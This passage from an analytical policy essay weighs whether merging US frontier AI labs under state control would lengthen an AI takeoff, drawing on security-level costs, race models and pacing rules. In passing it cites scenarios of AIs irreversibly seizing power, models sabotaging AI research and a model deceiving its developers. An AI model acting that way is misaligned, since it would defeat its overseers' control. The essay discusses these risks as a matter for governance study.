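| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Likely to reshape the organization |

At the fourth level, two people may have to be present to open the most sensitive material, and employees can work remotely only from approved locations. They face restrictions on foreign travel and publications, and they can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the facility. The last rule would severely hamper most software companies, but an AI developer could run its own model inside the facility.

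At the fifth level, nobody may have access to more than one of the most secret compartments. Staff might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think separating compartments is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. For example, someone improving the training data may need to know how colleagues have changed the model.

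These descriptions don't translate easily into a percentage. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report disagreed widely about how costly the strictest measures would be. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some argued for no more than the low tens. In the workshop and interviews for the 2026 report, the experts mostly agreed that high security is expensive and that it is necessary against the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether the secrets are worth the expense.

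Methods are harder to protect than weights. Weights are huge files that a company can lock up on its servers and let researchers use through a restricted program, but a researcher can memorize a method and leave with it. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea, explained in a ten-minute conversation, could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently. Strong secrecy could therefore slow other countries' takeoffs a great deal while slowing the American project less. But it doesn't speed up the American project, because a theft doesn't remove any of the project's knowledge.

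The highest security level would also take a long time to reach. In 2024 RAND considered it not yet possible, and some of the equipment still had to be developed. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from the third level to the fifth. At a 2024 workshop Dean cites, 15 of 27 security professionals doubted that the government could secure an entire frontier developer to that level within six months, even with a dedicated budget of over $100 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the buildings and clearances needed to protect research methods could take years.

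Twelve months of security work would take longer than the whole takeoff of a project with four times the chips and no loss of productivity. If officials began this work only when the Automated Coder arrived, they could either wait until the security was finished, which would use up all the time saved by pooling chips, or go ahead with weaker security and run most of the takeoff before full protection was ready. A government that wants both speed and the highest security therefore has to start building well before takeoff.

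A finished model is easier to secure than a research program. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models that engineers could build today with proven technology, but the software inside would be fixed. Researchers change their software all the time, and much of it comes from outside. RAND's benchmark for the fifth security level allows software only from inside the organization or from an extremely reliable source. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* guesses that a list of the software used by researchers at one frontier company would be longer than the post. An Automated Coder might be able to rewrite many of those programs in-house, so the delay from this restriction could shrink quickly once takeoff begins.

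Automation could also reduce other delays caused by security rules. AI researchers don't need clearances or living quarters. In Dean's scenario, the leading US company cuts the number of employees with broad access to its latest methods from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later, but research still accelerates enormously because AIs do most of the work. Compartments would still slow research, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool could reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another. To prevent this, the project would have to keep copies of its AI researchers apart, so each copy would learn less from the others' results.

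Security would cause some delay even without state control, because a private company that wanted to keep out China's best hackers would need many of the same measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only the government can supply the secure sites and counterintelligence that the fifth level requires, so such a company would also need the state's help. If officials would require these measures of private developers anyway, a government takeover would add little to the delay. There are also efforts to make strict security less of a burden. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call for standards optimized for productivity and suited to AI data centers.

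### Secrecy at Los Alamos

American officials often compare AI to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay critical of such comparisons. The original project produced a bomb in about three years despite being one of the most secretive research efforts in history.

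Groves's rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. He thought this would keep them focused as well as protect secrets. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, did not know what they were making.

Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, was an exception. Oppenheimer insisted that they be able to talk freely to each other, and he held a weekly colloquium for those with the right badge. Groves disliked this but allowed it. In return, the laboratory was tightly closed off from the outside, with fences, censored mail and travel restrictions.

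The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group at Los Alamos to which the rule did apply. Young army recruits were doing calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they completed three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb. They became excited, worked at night and invented better procedures, and the next nine problems took three months. That is nine times as fast, which would mean that secrecy and its effects had cut the group's output by almost 90 percent. But this is one man's recollection, and some of the gain came from working on several problems at once. The recruits also knew nothing about the purpose of their work, whereas even a heavily compartmentalized AI researcher would know what the project was for.

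The openness inside Los Alamos also left it more exposed to spying. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the theoretical division who had come with the British mission, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. Strict compartments might have limited what he could reveal, but they would also have made the designers' problems harder to solve. In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, ten respondents gave an average chance of 51 percent that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if officials selected the team to avoid this.

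An AI project could copy Los Alamos by putting its researchers in one large compartment with strong outer defenses. This would probably preserve most of their productivity, but it would fall short of RAND's highest security level for research methods. Stolen AI methods may also be more useful than stolen bomb designs were. The Soviet Union still needed years to produce plutonium, while a foreign AI company with enough chips could use a new training method almost immediately.

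The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the net effect of state control. No company was going to spend billions of dollars on an atomic bomb, so the government's money and authority made up for almost any inefficiency. AI companies already have the money, so the state would mainly add consolidation, and each percentage point of lost productivity would matter more.

### Sabotage

A national project might also provoke attacks. Forethought suggests that China could respond to centralization by trying harder to steal model weights or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Harris and Harris worry about hidden flaws in data center equipment, much of which depends on Chinese components. Replacing the Chinese suppliers would take years.

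Dean is one of the few forecasters to give numbers for sabotage. In his scenario, cyberattacks slow China's AI research by 40 percent by December 2027, while Chinese attacks slow the leading American company by only 5 percent, because American AIs are much better at hacking. Treated as losses of research productivity for a project with four times the chips, the 5 percent slowdown would add less than half a month and the 40 percent slowdown almost five months. The numbers are guesses for a fictional scenario, and Dean gives a larger effect on the American side in a footnote than in his table.

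Only some of this damage would result from the takeover, because China also has reasons to sabotage private companies, which may be easier targets. A central project has fewer systems to defend and better access to military help, but a successful attack on it could interrupt all of the country's frontier research at once.

### Whether a loss of half is plausible

Some critics of centralization argue that a badly run organization with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. Under Gan's equation, if the whole budget went into chips, the larger organization would have to lose more than 68 percent of its productivity to fall behind. Organizations do differ by this much, but usually only between the best and the worst, and a merger of the leading AI companies would start with capable teams.

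Thierer expects political control to replace experimentation with reviews, licensing and eventually a protected monopoly. His main historical examples are American airlines and broadcasting, which stagnated under regulation for decades. But a takeoff that lasts a year or two may end before such stagnation has much effect. Clearances, relocation and reorganization would slow a project from its first day, so they are stronger reasons to expect delay.

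Defenders of a government project accept that it would lose some speed. Harris and Harris expect security measures to slow development, and warn that falling behind China because of excessive security would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft. They propose that private companies lead an effort to build tools that make secure work more convenient, with prototypes within 12 months. Aschenbrenner's joint venture could limit disruption by keeping much of the companies' management.

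Suppose, for illustration, that research productivity falls by 19 percent because of average management, 15 percent because of security, 10 percent because of the loss of staff and 5 percent because of sabotage. The combined loss would be 41 percent, and a project with four times the chips would need 16.2 months for takeoff. If the merger also stopped research for three months at the start, the total would be 17.5 months, only two weeks less than a single company would need. Only the management figure has even a rough basis in data, but none of the four is extreme.

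A loss of half is therefore plausible even for a competent project, but only if several things go wrong together. A project that kept the companies' own managers, waived clearance rules for its best researchers and let them talk freely inside a single secure perimeter might lose only 10 to 25 percent and finish in 12 to 14 months, though it would be easier to spy on.

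## Would one merged project go slower than competing companies?

The estimates so far assume that a merged project uses half of its chips for research, like a company in Gan's baseline. A project without rivals might choose a much smaller share, and takeoff could then last longer despite the extra chips. That depends on why competing companies hurry and whether the government in charge would still have a rival.

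### Why rivals hurry

Gan treats the race as a game between equal companies, each of which picks a research share and keeps it throughout takeoff. Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. If companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only mean more months with dangerous models, and no company in the game would slow down.

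A catastrophe at any company destroys all of them. If they avoid one, half of the industry's value goes to a single winner and the companies share the rest equally. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning, and one that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces this total. A month worth 8 percent raises the chance of getting through takeoff safely by about 8 percent of its current level, for example from 25 to 27 percent. A company's hurdle is the minimum value at which it accepts a month of delay.

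### Deriving the hurdle

Suppose three equal companies compete for a prize worth 3, and each also keeps an amount worth 1 whether or not it wins. Each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it expects 2 in total.

Suppose one company speeds up and arrives a month before the others. Its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff of 2, a gain of 2.5 percent. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

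Speeding up also adds risk. If all three companies sped up by a month, total risk would rise by the full value of a month. If only one does, total risk rises by a third of that. The extra risk threatens the other two companies as well, but the company that speeds up doesn't count their losses. It therefore gains from speeding up as long as a third of the value of a month is below 2.75 percent, so a month must be worth less than 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3 percent.

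For N companies the formula is:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, π is one half, and the two terms are 0.75 percent and 7.5 percent.

A common rule limits the speed of every developer at once, so all the companies arrive together. Because no company can improve its odds by hurrying and the industry counts all of the added risk, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent a month. The hurdle for three racing companies is 33 times as high, so they refuse many months of delay that would leave all of them better off.

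A merged project with no rivals would have the same low hurdle as companies under a common rule, because when N is 1 the last term of the formula disappears, leaving only the discount rate.

| Who is developing | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Two racing companies | 5.0 | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
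| Three racing companies | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five racing companies | 10.6 or more | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

Sixty-nine months isn't a realistic forecast for a single project. It requires the project to use less than a thousandth of its chips for research, which makes sense in the model only because it leaves out the benefits the public would lose by waiting. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the companies would choose a research share of 7.7 percent and finish in 30 months.

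The 18 months for three companies also reflects an assumption rather than a finding, because Gan chose κ to make three racers put half of their chips into research. The model is more useful for showing how the pace changes with the number of rivals and the importance of arriving first. Three companies would take 29.4 months if a head start mattered half as much, and 14.6 months if it mattered twice as much.

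### Limits of the calculation

The companies hurry because they compete for the prize and because they ignore the risk they impose on each other. How much of the danger comes from competition depends on which of these causes is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each company already counted all of the risk from its own research, the chance would start at 33 percent, and removing the prize would account for only 39 percent of that improvement. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

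Merging all developers would remove both causes at once, so the order would matter only if a government tackled just one of them, for instance by making companies liable for the risk they create.

Under some assumptions, no value of κ makes three racing companies choose a 50 percent research share. This happens when takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because hurrying then shortens the time spent with dangerous models so much that delay loses much of its value. It also happens when the chance of catastrophe would be above about 49 percent even with a year's pause at the start, or when more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having capable models rather than from building better ones.

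The calculation also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because companies would choose a research share above 50 percent even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. At 5 percent, a month of delay is worth 0.31 percent when companies use half their chips for research. That barely exceeds the 0.25 percent hurdle for a project with no rivals, so such a project would slow down very little. A merger therefore slows takeoff substantially only if the people in charge believe the danger is large.

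How much the number of companies matters also depends on how their risks add up. The figures in the table assume that the industry's total risk at a given research share is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of risk, the hurdle for two companies rises from 5.0 to 7.5 percent. Going from three companies to two would then slow the race much less.

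### Two other models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, which agrees with Gan. However, in the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. A state takeover reduces the number of competitors but gives the remaining project more chips, so its net effect could be to delay AGI or to speed it up.

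In this model, more resources don't always increase the risk. In a small enough market, companies expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources reduce the risk because companies spend some of them on safety. In a larger market, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same account suggests that a government project could make private competitors more cautious if it put safety before speed. Running such a project is a different policy from taking the competitors over.

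In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety knowledge, and neither has reason to race regardless of the danger. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable. Both companies would prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about alone.

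In one of their examples, a company with a small lead could slow down enough for safety to keep pace, but its rival would keep racing, even after catching up. The leader would get a short period without risk but lose its lead. This is worth about 1.5 percent less to it than racing from the start, so it doesn't slow down. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to wait for it.

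Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Suppose safety improves half as fast as companies can advance their models, and a company can keep new models secret for six months. By racing in secret, it could gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed research before its rival noticed. The rival might then race too, but the company would keep its lead. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep holding back only if racing would be discovered soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators report on models before release.

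A state takeover would end such secrecy between the companies it merged, but it could increase secrecy between countries. The security measures that protect a national project from spies also hide its progress from foreign governments, which would have to guess how advanced the project was.

### A race between countries

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and the hurdle argument does partly apply there. A government counts the risk to its own country but has little reason to count the risk it imposes on other countries, and it may value arriving first more than a company does.

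If only two national projects remained and arriving first mattered as much to them as it does to Gan's companies, their hurdle would be 5.0 percent a month. If a head start mattered twice as much, because the governments expected military superiority as well as market share, the hurdle would be 9.5 percent a month, and the two countries would race harder than the three companies.

Forethought notes that teams inside a merged project might still race each other. A merger would also remove useful kinds of competition, since rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If safety research slowed down as a result, each month of delay would be worth less.

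### Using a lead to pause

Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought points out that a merged project could allow more caution by giving the United States a larger lead. A country far ahead has less reason to race and can pause without falling behind between human-level AI and superintelligence, when time for safety work matters most.

Gan's formula for the odds of winning supports the first part of this. Two equal competitors would each have a hurdle of 5.0 percent. If one gets a year ahead, its chance of winning rises to 71 percent, another month adds less, and its hurdle falls to about 3.5 percent. The competitor behind gains slightly more from each month than before, so it has no reason to relax.

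Suppose a Chinese project enters takeoff six months after the leading American company, and each would need 18 months to complete it. Under the arrival-time formula, a merger that gives the American side four times the computing power would cut its takeoff to 11.2 months and extend its lead to almost 13 months. The merged project could then pause for nearly seven months and still finish six months ahead.

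Forethought's main objection is that China might respond by centralizing too. If China also quadrupled the computing power of its leading project, the American lead would return to six months and both countries would finish about seven months earlier than without the mergers. The lead could even shrink if China were better at centralizing. Stalin responded to the bombing of Hiroshima in a similar way, setting up a special committee within two weeks to run the Soviet bomb program and giving it first claim on resources. China might find it harder to respond this way if it couldn't get enough advanced chips.

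Another objection is that a government that justified a takeover by the need to beat China could find it harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was not close to a bomb. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, and a government would probably find new purposes for an AI project as well.

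Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably intensify the race with China. Its confidence is low because nobody knows how far the speedup from pooling resources would outweigh the slowdown from bureaucracy, or how strongly China would react.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for a national race to superintelligence undermines itself. The case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

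If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, its rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. They would have less reason to attack if they could steal the technology, but then the project would lose its lead. Strong security could therefore increase the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

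Winning would be dangerous too. An AI powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people commanding it enormous power over their fellow citizens.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing no matter what the other did. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

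With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders may also value victory more than their citizens do, because the concentration of power that threatens the public would benefit whoever held it.

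Other researchers disagree about whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it could. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Suicide Region*. If a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, each government expects the same harm whether it proceeds or waits, so fear of catastrophe doesn't make either of them wait. This depends on each government expecting its rival to go ahead anyway. If one country's restraint would make the other stop, waiting does reduce the risk.

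Cooperation would also require each side to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is more skeptical, calling traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI. The same chips can serve customers one day and train a frontier model the next, which makes monitoring difficult. A state takeover might help a little by putting the work in fewer places, if the government let foreign inspectors in.

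### The American position

The current US government says it doesn't want to slow down AI development. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, but President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

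Trump's reasoning is almost the reverse of the lead-and-pause argument. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot," and gave this as a reason to keep going and not to cooperate. A country with a larger lead loses less by pausing, but a larger lead has no effect on the pace if the government treats the lead itself as the goal.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated slowdown. If the administration took over their companies now, control over the pace would move from executives who say they want this slowdown to a president who doesn't. In Gan's terms, the merger would remove the domestic rivals, but a president who thinks the danger is imaginary would see no value in a month of delay.

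That position could change after an accident, an election or an agreement with China. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's attitude to AI safety even with Xi's. If a government took over AI development, the effect on speed could depend heavily on whether it feared AI itself or losing the race to build it.

### A rough case

Suppose that a takeover merges the American companies and leaves a single foreign rival. Gan's race between two equal companies can stand in for the contest between countries, although Gan doesn't use it this way. Each of the two racers uses 11 percent of its chips for research. If the American project does so with four times the computing power of a single company, the arrival-time formula gives:

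12 × log₂(1 + ½ × √(0.50/0.11) × (2^1.5 − 1)) ≈ 18.7 months

In this case, the result is close to the original 18 months because the caution from having fewer rivals roughly cancels the speed from having more chips.

The calculation holds the research share fixed at 11 percent. A project that could choose a new share would go slower. In Gan's model, both progress and danger depend on the research share multiplied by the computing power. With four times the chips, the project could match the pace of an ordinary two-company race with a research share of only 2.7 percent, and takeoff would last 27.7 months. More than 90 percent of the pooled chips would then serve customers. A government that had taken over the industry to win would be unlikely to use them that way.

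| What a project with four times the chips does | Research share | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Stops serving customers and puts everything except safety research into the race | 95 percent | 8.8 months |
| Keeps the share of three racing companies | 50 percent | 11.2 months |
| Adopts the share of two racing companies | 11 percent | 18.7 months |
| Does the same but loses 25 percent of its research productivity | 11 percent | 22.2 months |
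| Chooses its share again, with one equal rival | 2.7 percent | 27.7 months |

Two assumptions discussed earlier would make the project faster than it is in the rough case. If each developer brings a fixed amount of danger, two racers choose a research share between 25 and 50 percent, and takeoff with four times the chips lasts between 11 and 14 months. If a head start matters twice as much to countries as to companies, the share rises above 75 percent and takeoff lasts less than 10 months.

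The comparison also depends on how many companies would otherwise be racing. Gan's baseline has three, but with four or five, takeoff in the model lasts 14.6 months even without a merger. Compared with that, the merged project in the rough case would lengthen takeoff by about four months.

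## How far could safety rules slow a takeoff without a state takeover?

A government could slow a takeoff without owning the AI companies by limiting what they do with their chips and models. The most detailed proposals for the United States come from the AI Futures Project, which worked them out in about a week in August 2026, shortly after employees of the leading companies asked for the power to pace AI research. The group calls its ideas tentative and thinks that US rules alone could gain "at most a year or so".

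Competition from China limits how far US safety rules could slow a takeoff. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped altogether, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. US rules would therefore slow China down too, and the US government could relax them if China got close.

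### Limits on chips and models

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their chips to run existing models for outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies could reduce the effect by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models, but nobody could train a new frontier model. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let some research continue.

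One such rule would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. A company could cheat by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and counting this as customer use, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

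Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and the companies know far more about it than a regulator does. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of all their work on the safety chips, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum share for safety could start at 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies misused all of it.

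The group assumes that safety research would still improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the chips would, which makes the effective research share 10 percent. With that share, the arrival-time formula from Gan's model gives a takeoff of 28.2 months, ten months longer than at full speed.

Another proposal would let companies use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before it started working on its successors, and models capable of sabotaging that work would get the chance later. The rule has the largest effect when takeoff is fast, because models nine months apart then differ the most. The group hopes that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would need to inspect a model's work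 and decide whether it counted as AI research.

### A limit on risk

The group would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum probability. People call this a safety-case regime, after the detailed argument a company makes that its systems are safe.

In the group's worked example, the assessors believe a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that AIs irreversibly seize power. They think the regime could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three frontier companies, that is an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. For comparison, US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

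A limit of 1 percent risk per company per month keeps the combined chance of catastrophe near 40 percent only if takeoff still lasts about 18 months. Three companies that each run that risk have a combined chance of catastrophe of 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30 months. A regime that added a year to takeoff would therefore need a monthly limit below 0.6 percent per company to keep the combined chance at about 40 percent.

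A risk limit has some advantages over a speed limit. A company could meet it by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers. A risk limit would also slow companies most near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous and a month of safety work by capable AIs is most valuable.

Westover (2026) has since argued against this approach on the group's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The post points out that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment, and under heavy pressure to let progress continue, they might approve dangerous models. Waiting for a model to fail an assessment could also mean slowing down too late. Westover would start with blunter rules, such as a six-month wait before companies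 use a new model for AI research.

The August post concedes part of this, warning that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on chips would apply to every company equally. Risk limits are probably the best rule for a competent regulator with years to prepare, but a poor one for a government that has to act within months.

### Compute overhang

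Limits on research delay a takeoff less than they seem to, mostly because chips keep accumulating while the limits are in force. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on training to cause rapid progress later. First, the restriction must end suddenly or companies must evade it. Second, companies must then be able to largely catch up to where they would have been without it.

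Suppose the government pauses research for 12 months on the day the Automated Coder arrives. A company then resumes with four times as many chips and finishes takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18, like the company in the earlier example that enters takeoff a year late. Including the pause, takeoff ends after 23.2 months, only about five months later than it would have without the pause.

Longer pauses lose a smaller share of their length to the overhang, but they make the eventual takeoff more abrupt. With a pause of P months at the start, the takeoff finishes 12 × log₂(2^(P/12) + 2^1.5 − 1) months after the pause begins. A two-year pause delays the end by 12.5 months, and the takeoff that follows lasts only 6.5 months.

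A limit on the number of chips would prevent this. If companies could add no chips during the 12-month pause, the delay would be the full 12 months. If they could only double their chips in that year instead of quadrupling them, the delay would be 8.4 months.

A government could also cap the research share instead of pausing research. A cap of about 21 percent throughout takeoff delays its end as much as the 12-month pause does. In Gan's model, the common rule that may add at most 12 months has a research share of 7.7 percent and a 30-month takeoff, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

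The timing of the extra months matters too. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about three months. A good rule would stretch that part, and the model's equations show how well each rule does so:

| Rule, starting with the Automated Coder | Months until takeoff ends | Months in the second half of the climb |
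|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 2.9 |
| 12-month pause while chips accumulate | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Only models at least nine months old do research | 25.3 | 6.1 |
| Research share of 15 percent | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| Research share of 10 percent | 28.2 | 3.7 |
| 12-month pause with no new chips | 30 | 2.9 |
| Research share of 7.7 percent | 30 | 3.8 |
| No new chips at all, half of them for research | 31.7 | 7.6 |

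The pause during which chips accumulate shortens the most dangerous stretch. The limits on the research share in the table lengthen it by less than a month, because the company has many more chips by then. Even a research share close to zero could not stretch the second half beyond 4.8 months. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that fixed shares cause most of their delay at low levels of capability.

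The rule on older models looks much better by this measure. It adds only seven months in total, but more than doubles the time spent in the second half. The calculation treats the models available in the first nine months as equal to the first Automated Coder, but they would be weaker, so the true delay would be somewhat longer.

Freezing the supply of chips would do the most to slow the second half of the climb, but it would be expensive and hard to sustain. Westover suggests a narrower version that limits spending on chips for AI research to 10 percent of what companies spent on computing power at the end of 2026. If this fixed a company's research chips at a tenth of the total it had on the first day of takeoff, completing the climb would take 71 months, two and a half times as long as if research got 10 percent of a growing total. Unless foreign competitors accepted a similar limit, they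 would overtake the US companies long before then.

Chips matter more in other models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. That model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it suits the years before the Automated Coder better than takeoff. The forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that an AI company with a tenth of the research computing power would take about six times as long to go through takeoff, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

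Gan's exponent makes research only 3.2 times slower in that case, just outside the range. The difference has little effect on the length of the takeoff. If the baseline stays at 18 months, cutting the research share from 50 to 5 percent gives a takeoff of 33 months with Gan's exponent, and 36 months with an exponent high enough to make research six times slower on a tenth of the chips. In both cases the growing supply of chips makes up for most of the cut.

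The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that, because of the overhang, a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen that period and could even shorten it. Nobody knows in advance when the period will come. The essay therefore argues for limits that a government can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax with a variable rate.

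### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how little a narrow limit achieves. In November 2026 the company delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

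The delay is so short because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks on experiments, data and better training methods, and the postponed run will benefit from what they find. Under Gan's formula, even a company that stopped all research for six weeks at the start of takeoff would finish only about 15 days late. If the pause idled only a quarter of its research chips, the company would finish about two days late.

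Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this kind of wait to slow takeoff more than the training delay would. If the 60-to-90-day wait started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay it by about four weeks.

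Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results, with a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is more a check on the calculation than independent evidence. The total delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each delayed model also starts helping to build the next one later. But it isn't much longer, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

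Limits on research chips could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research at 15 percent of a company's chips from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Gan's formula gives only 7.4 months for the same cap, but it starts the cap at the Automated Coder and assumes that companies would otherwise use half of their chips for research, compared with 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a cap with a wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait helps more in the long run.

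### Enforcement

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify it by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the results. They count any job that improves models as capability work, even if the improvement is a side effect, so that companies gain less by relabeling research as safety work.

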